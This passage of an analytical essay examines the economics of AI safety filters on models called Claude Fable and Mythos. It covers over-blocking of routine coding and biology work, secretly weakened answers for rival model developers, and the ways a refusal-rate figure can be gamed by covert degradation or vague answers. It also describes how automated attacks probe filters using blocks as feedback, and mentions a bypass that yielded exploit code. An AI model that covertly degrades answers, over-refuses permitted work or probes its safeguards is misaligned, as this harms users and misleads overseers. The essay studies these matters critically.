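A company may have less financial reason to improve a filter after launch. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a week, including $3 million from biology. Before launch, each week spent improving the filter costs the company $100 million. Afterwards it costs $3 million, so the financial pressure to finish the work falls by 97%. Anthropic fixed the problem for most everyday biology questions within two months, but said in August that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Weaker financial pressure would explain the difference, but so would the greater danger of professional work, and the public record isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

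### The hidden limits on AI-development work

Anthropic handled requests about building frontier language models differently. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply small trained changes to the model. The user would not see any of this. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

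The technical barrier's stated purpose was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally strong safeguards. Anthropic noted that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but said the barrier would also stop those most willing to break the terms.

In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic separately justified the secrecy by arguing that a hidden safeguard avoids the problem of probing and can also be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that probing would be harder because automated attacks try many variations of a prompt and use each block as feedback, and a slightly worse answer gives them much less information than a notice does.

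Readers of the essay disagreed about whether secretly weakening the model's answers would work against a determined rival. One argued that a state-backed laboratory would learn to spot the weakened answers after studying them for a few hours. Another replied that a laboratory that had never seen the full-strength answers would have nothing to compare them with. The essay's author also asked why, if hidden safeguards resist attack better, Anthropic did not hide those for cybersecurity, where misuse seemed more serious.

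Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate danger to justify monopolies. By contrast, the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that a company may legitimately refuse to help its rivals build models, and that the serious mistake was the secrecy.

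In the model, secrecy lowers $\beta$ because users who can't tell that a filter weakened an answer can't complain or leave over it. They still get less useful answers. The essay makes the same argument and adds that without such complaints the company loses information it needs to fix errors, and that the filter's scope could grow without anyone noticing. *Anthropic Reverses Course on Hidden AI Restrictions Following Developer Backlash* reports that developers objected to paying for expensive answers that the company had deliberately made worse.

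This case also needs an extra term, because a company might profit from obstructing its rivals. If it gains $g$ from each legitimate request it blocks, $\beta L$ in the rule becomes $\beta L - g$. Once $g$ exceeds $\beta L$, the company has no selfish reason to avoid false positives. There is no evidence that Anthropic made this calculation, and its stated target was narrow, but outsiders had no way to check.

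The policy ended faster than the model would have predicted. Anthropic had disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page document, and that disclosure was enough to make AI researchers in general doubt the model's answers. The company gave up the secrecy within two days.

More visible safeguards had a drawback, as Anthropic had argued. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Another commenter on the essay was soon rerouted to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice. Visible rerouting may therefore affect more people but inconvenience some of them very little.

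### The return after US export controls

The export controls of 12 June applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. In one case, the Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code demonstrating an exploit.

Anthropic reported that the added danger was close to zero because every other model it tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company still lost nearly three weeks of Fable sales. If its account is right, that loss was far greater than the harm, so $\alpha$ was well above 1 for this kind of incident.

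A company in that position can be expected to become too strict about whatever the government is watching, and Anthropic did become stricter. It admitted accepting more wrong flags on routine coding as a tradeoff, as Poireault (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. After the model came back, users found coding more restricted and basic biology questions blocked, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

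The government may have had a better reason than this suggests. A small gap in a filter can indicate larger ones, and Anthropic had an interest in calling the gap small. The company replied that many bypasses unlock only one minor behaviour. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

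Anthropic also proposed scoring each bypass to make official reactions more proportionate. The score would reflect how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. If governments used such a score to decide when to act, companies would have less reason to block harmless work just to avoid a minor embarrassment.

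By September the pressure came from customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents looser cybersecurity filters, lower prices and new privacy options as responses to customer feedback. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that addressing such concerns could become as necessary to a release as greater intelligence. In the model, complaints from paying customers raise $\beta$ and lead to a looser filter. But Anthropic had also improved its classifiers, which would have reduced false positives even if no customers had complained.

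### Access for verified professionals

Verifying users and giving them a different threshold can work better than using one threshold for everyone. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests from the public is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 from verified users. Tightening the invented filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 is worthwhile for the public if a missed harm is at least 2,250 times as bad as a wrongful block, but for verified users only if it is at least 22,500 times as bad. If a missed harm is actually 5,000 times as bad, the company should use 0.4 for the public and 0.7 for verified users, who would face a tenth as many wrongful blocks as they would at 0.4.

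Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that biology needs checks on users like those that banks use against money laundering. They reason that software can't reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a filter that inspects content can miss new threats. In the first of their three proposed tiers, research institutions would vouch for their scientists.

The companies' programmes are narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts selected institutions that already have a service agreement, after considering their biosafety, security and intended use. It allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks anything associated with weapons. Applicants have to go through an OpenAI account representative, and an independent researcher is unlikely to have one.

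Anthropic announced in June that some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. Twelve weeks later, on 1 September, it reported enrolling the first participants in a programme developed with the US government. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply for advanced biology capabilities, and security teams could apply for advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

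Verification moves part of the burden from the company to the applicant, who has to prove a legitimate purpose and wait. Students, small firms and researchers outside the approved countries may never qualify. Attackers also have a strong motive to apply or steal a verified account, and if vetting stops few of them, the benefit in the calculation above disappears. Access programmes could also weaken the pressure to improve the public filter, since the professionals it affects most would no longer complain about it.

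### How a single metric invites gaming

A company that publishes only its refusal rate can lower it without helping anyone. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1,000 of a million legitimate requests, and each full answer is worth 1. The table compares five hypothetical ways of handling the flagged requests.

| What happens to the 1,000 requests | Refusal rate | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses them all | 0.10% | 1,000 |
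| A weaker model answers, keeping 80% of the value | 0% | 200 |
| The assistant secretly weakens its answers, keeping 40% | 0% | 600 |
| The assistant gives vague answers worth 10% | 0% | 900 |
| Half the users stop asking, and the assistant refuses the rest | 0.05% | 1,000 |

Three of these companies could advertise a refusal rate of zero, even though their users lose the value of between 200 and 900 answers. Publishing only the detection rate would encourage companies to block too much, because a filter that blocks everything detects every attack. A company could also meet a false-positive target by counting more of its blocks as correct.

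Figures can mislead unintentionally. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same improvement as both 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives and around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. If a third of the earlier interventions had been correct and those had continued, 60% fewer false positives would have reduced interventions by only 40%. Both figures can be true of the same sessions if nearly all the earlier interventions were wrong, or if correct ones also fell. The second explanation is plausible, since Anthropic had also relaxed its rules.

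Benchmark scores can hide the use of a second model when safeguards intervene. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 zero for any task on which its safeguards intervened. On most other benchmarks, an Opus model finished those tasks and the results counted toward Fable's score. If safeguards intervened on 10% of tasks and Opus could complete half of those, counting Opus's results would raise the score by 5 points. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports that some outside evaluators withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would store them for 30 days, which made independent checks harder.

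Publishing several measures together makes them harder to game. A company that reported refusals, reroutings, missed attacks and completed tasks for the same traffic could not improve one measure by quietly worsening another. Outsiders would still need to check that the definitions had stayed the same.

### Notices, reason codes, appeals and bills

When a filter blocks a legitimate request, the company's procedures determine who bears the consequences. A notice lets the user decide whether to accept the weaker answer. With a reason code, a developer can also see what to fix. For example, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a request can trigger a refusal by asking the model to write out its reasoning in a set format. No other model is recommended for such requests, so the developer needs to change the prompt. Without the code, the developer might waste hours trying other models.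 But the code also gives attackers some of the feedback that Anthropic's hidden safeguards withheld.

Developers who build products on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves, and if the fallback model is too busy, the customer still gets a refusal. The refused attempt also counts towards the developer's usage limit. After a fallback, Anthropic's system may send later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids paying for repeated refusals, but it means the weaker model also answers harmless follow-up questions.

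Anthropic's users can report a wrongful block through a feedback button, and security professionals can apply for verification. Reports may improve the filter for later users, but the person reporting still has to get an answer some other way. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would shift more of the burden to the company. At $5 of staff time per appeal, 1,000 appeals against wrongful blocks would cost the company $5,000, giving it a direct reason to prevent such blocks. Attackers could flood the system with appeals, so the company would probably have to limit appeals or charge for those that fail.

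Billing rules can have the opposite effect. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that Fable refused before producing any output. By September it charged for these refusals when they concerned biology, the development of competing models or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not cybersecurity. Anthropic wanted to make large-scale attacks on its filters more expensive, and it chose the categories where it measured few false positives.

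The charge depends on the length of the request, though, not on how suspicious it is. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text), a 2,000-token attack prompt costs 2 cents, so 10,000 attempts cost $200. A biologist whose agent sends 100,000 tokens of uncached notes and data pays $1 for a single refusal, 50 times what the attacker pays per attempt. If an Opus model then answers, the biologist pays for that too. Anthropic counts blocks on professional virology and toxicology as correct, so a low false positive rate does not protect scientists in those fields from the charge.

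In the model, charging for wrongful blocks lowers $\beta$ because the company recovers some of its lost revenue. Free refusals raise $\beta$ because the company pays for the computation and earns nothing. Anthropic's rule therefore gives it a stronger financial reason to reduce errors in cybersecurity than in biology, where a wrongly blocked user may have the most to lose.
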